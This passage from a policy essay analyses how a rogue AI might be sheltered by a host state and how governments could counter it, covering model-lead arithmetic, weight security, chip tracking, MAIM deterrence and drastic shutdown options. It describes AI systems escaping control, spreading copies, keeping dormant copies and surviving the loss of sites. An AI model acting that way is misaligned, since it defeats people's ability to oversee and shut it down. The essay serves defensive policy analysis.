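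A single model given by a sponsor would probably stay ahead of free models for four to eight months. If the sponsor handed it over three months before anyone released an equally good closed model, the range would be seven to eleven months. To keep a rogue AI ahead for longer, the sponsor would have to keep supplying new models. If free models take L months to catch up and the sponsor wants a lead of at least m months at all times, it must deliver a new model every L − m months.

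| Time free models take to catch up | Deliveries a year to avoid losing the lead | Deliveries a year to stay at least two months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 6 |
| 6 months | 2 | 3 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2 |

The sponsor in these calculations always has the world's best model to give. Only a few US companies come close to that, so most governments would have to steal each new model first. A North Korean host, for example, might need two or three thefts a year to keep giving its guest a better model than anyone could download.

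Having more hardware is another way to keep a lasting advantage. Even if everyone has the same open-weight model, an AI with a thousand servers can do far more work than one with ten, and it could use some of the chips to train an improved version. This is the best remaining argument that a rogue AI would need a state, but it would need the state to provide a large site that the police can't enter, rather than an occasional secret file.

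The arithmetic depends on companies continuing to release strong open models. If they stopped for commercial reasons, or if governments forbade the releases, open models would stop improving and a stolen model could keep its lead over them for years. AISI also warns that its results do not show whether open models will match the unusually large improvements in cyber skill it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

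Defenders can use the best closed models, so a group whose model is better than the free ones does not necessarily have a lead over defenders. But a secret model from a sponsor would remove much of the defenders' advantage while it was new, and some attacks take far less than four months.

### Guarding the weights

A group needs to steal a model's weights only once, so AI companies have a strong reason to guard them as a government guards nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection against hackers and employees who might leak a model for money or out of conviction, though they accept that tight security can slow a company's own research.

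By the arithmetic above, keeping one model secret delays an equivalent free model by only four to eight months. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. That is little time for a hospital that takes a year to update its computers. Restoring good security after a theft would still be worthwhile, because a thief who can't steal the next model soon loses the advantage. The exception would be a stolen model good enough to improve itself, since the thief might not need to steal another.

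Protecting closed models does little if a company later releases an equally dangerous one for free. Once weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, and AISI notes that users can often remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose openly releasing the most advanced American models.

The opposing case is that open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers can adapt in a week but hospitals cannot. Open models have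 other advantages. Users can run them privately, and researchers can study them in ways that closed models don't allow.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different models. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face but was not the most dangerous system available. Testing each open model before release would keep most of the benefits and could stop the release of the rare model that is much more dangerous than its predecessors. American rules alone would not achieve this, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk have reportedly not covered open models so far.

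### Chips, power and spare parts

Navies can stop a boat full of missile parts, as they have done off Yemen, but model weights can cross a border through any internet connection. Governments can realistically stop only physical goods. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track shipments of advanced chips, keep inventories of them, and require each chip to carry software that reports its location. Inspectors would also check that owners who say they have scrapped old chips really have.

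Tracking should work best against large sites. A missing shipment of 8,000 chips would leave a large gap in an inventory, and a site that used them would need its own power supply. Tracking would be much less useful against a single server running a free model. It also comes late, because companies have already sold many chips that can't report their location.

Cutting off new chips would also work slowly. A missile is gone once a group fires it, but a chip can work for years. If a tenth of a site's chips failed each year (an invented figure), 59 per cent would still be running after five years. The site would fall behind sooner than that suggests, because others would be buying faster chips. Cutting off electricity is quicker where a neighbour supplies it, as Thailand did for the scam compounds in Myanmar.

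### Threatening the host

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI, or risked losing control of a very powerful system, could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and hidden interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centre or its power plant. Governments would make these steps clear in advance so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war.

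"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. No above-ground data centre can withstand hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build.

The proposal is mainly about great powers that are building their own AI, but other governments could make the same threat against a state that sheltered a rogue one. The host would have a building at a fixed address, which is more than can be said for a militia hiding rockets in a village. But the threat would work less well against a host, for several reasons:

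- Sabotage can ruin an unfinished training run, whereas an AI that already has copies elsewhere would survive the loss of one site.
- A huge training centre is easy to see from space, but a site with a thousand servers looks much like any other small data centre.
- Hendrycks and colleagues say that their system works only if dangerous AI stays with rational governments. Their answer to pariah states, which are among the likeliest hosts, is to deny them chips and models.

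Their historical example for covert sabotage is also mixed. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran repaired the damage and later enriched far more uranium, to a much higher level.

Iran's persistence in arming the Houthis also suggests that threats might not stop a state from hosting an AI. A threat would work only if it was severe enough to outweigh the AI's value to the host, and if other governments agreed that the AI was dangerous.

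A host that has been deceived about the AI it is sheltering poses a different problem. If it expects punishment, it has a reason to keep quiet once it learns the truth. Governments could instead promise not to punish a host that reports a rogue AI promptly and lets inspectors in. Governments would give up little by doing this, and officials who discovered the AI would have a safer choice than continuing to hide it. A host might abuse the offer by sheltering an AI for profit and reporting it only when discovery looked likely, so the promise would need a time limit.

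### If the AI has already spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three drastic options the United States could use alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He finds none of them reliable.

The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A strong enough pulse over a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions, and the walls of many data centres would still protect the machines inside. Other nuclear powers might also think the United States had begun a nuclear war.

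The second is to shut down the internet. Disrupting its central directory of addresses may be the most practical way to try, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the directory have their headquarters in the United States. But most connections would continue for about a day, and a very capable AI might not need the directory. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

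Vermeer finds the third option more promising but very speculative. Defenders would release specialised AI programs that either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. They could give these programs entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have only hijacked machines. The danger is that a program capable of winning this contest might also escape human control.

He concludes that governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and on planning for one with other countries. But he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better where the target is known. His results are therefore less discouraging in the case of an AI that depends on one host, because most of its capacity might be in a few places. The difficulty in that case is political, since the host's army would be guarding those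 sites.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes responding to a loss of control of an AI in escalating steps. The first are closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. If those fail, governments would shut down networks and computing centres, and in the worst case power supplies. He argues that an AI operating around the world would depend on data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots, so people would not have to outwit it if they could shut these off. They would also have to find any dormant copies before restoring service, or the AI could return.

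He sets geopolitics aside in his plan, although he recognises that shutting down an AI in several countries would require cooperation or violate a country's sovereignty. A sponsor's protection would matter most here, because entering a guarded site in a hostile country could lead to war.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose relying less on threats than MAIM does. They want the United States to make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient, whatever course the technology takes. Gruetzemacher thinks resilience could even deter an AI, because a takeover would look less likely to succeed. Resilience would also make governments more willing to order a shutdown, since they would expect less harm from it. But resilience does not remove an AI that a host is protecting, so it can complement pressure on the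 host but not replace it.
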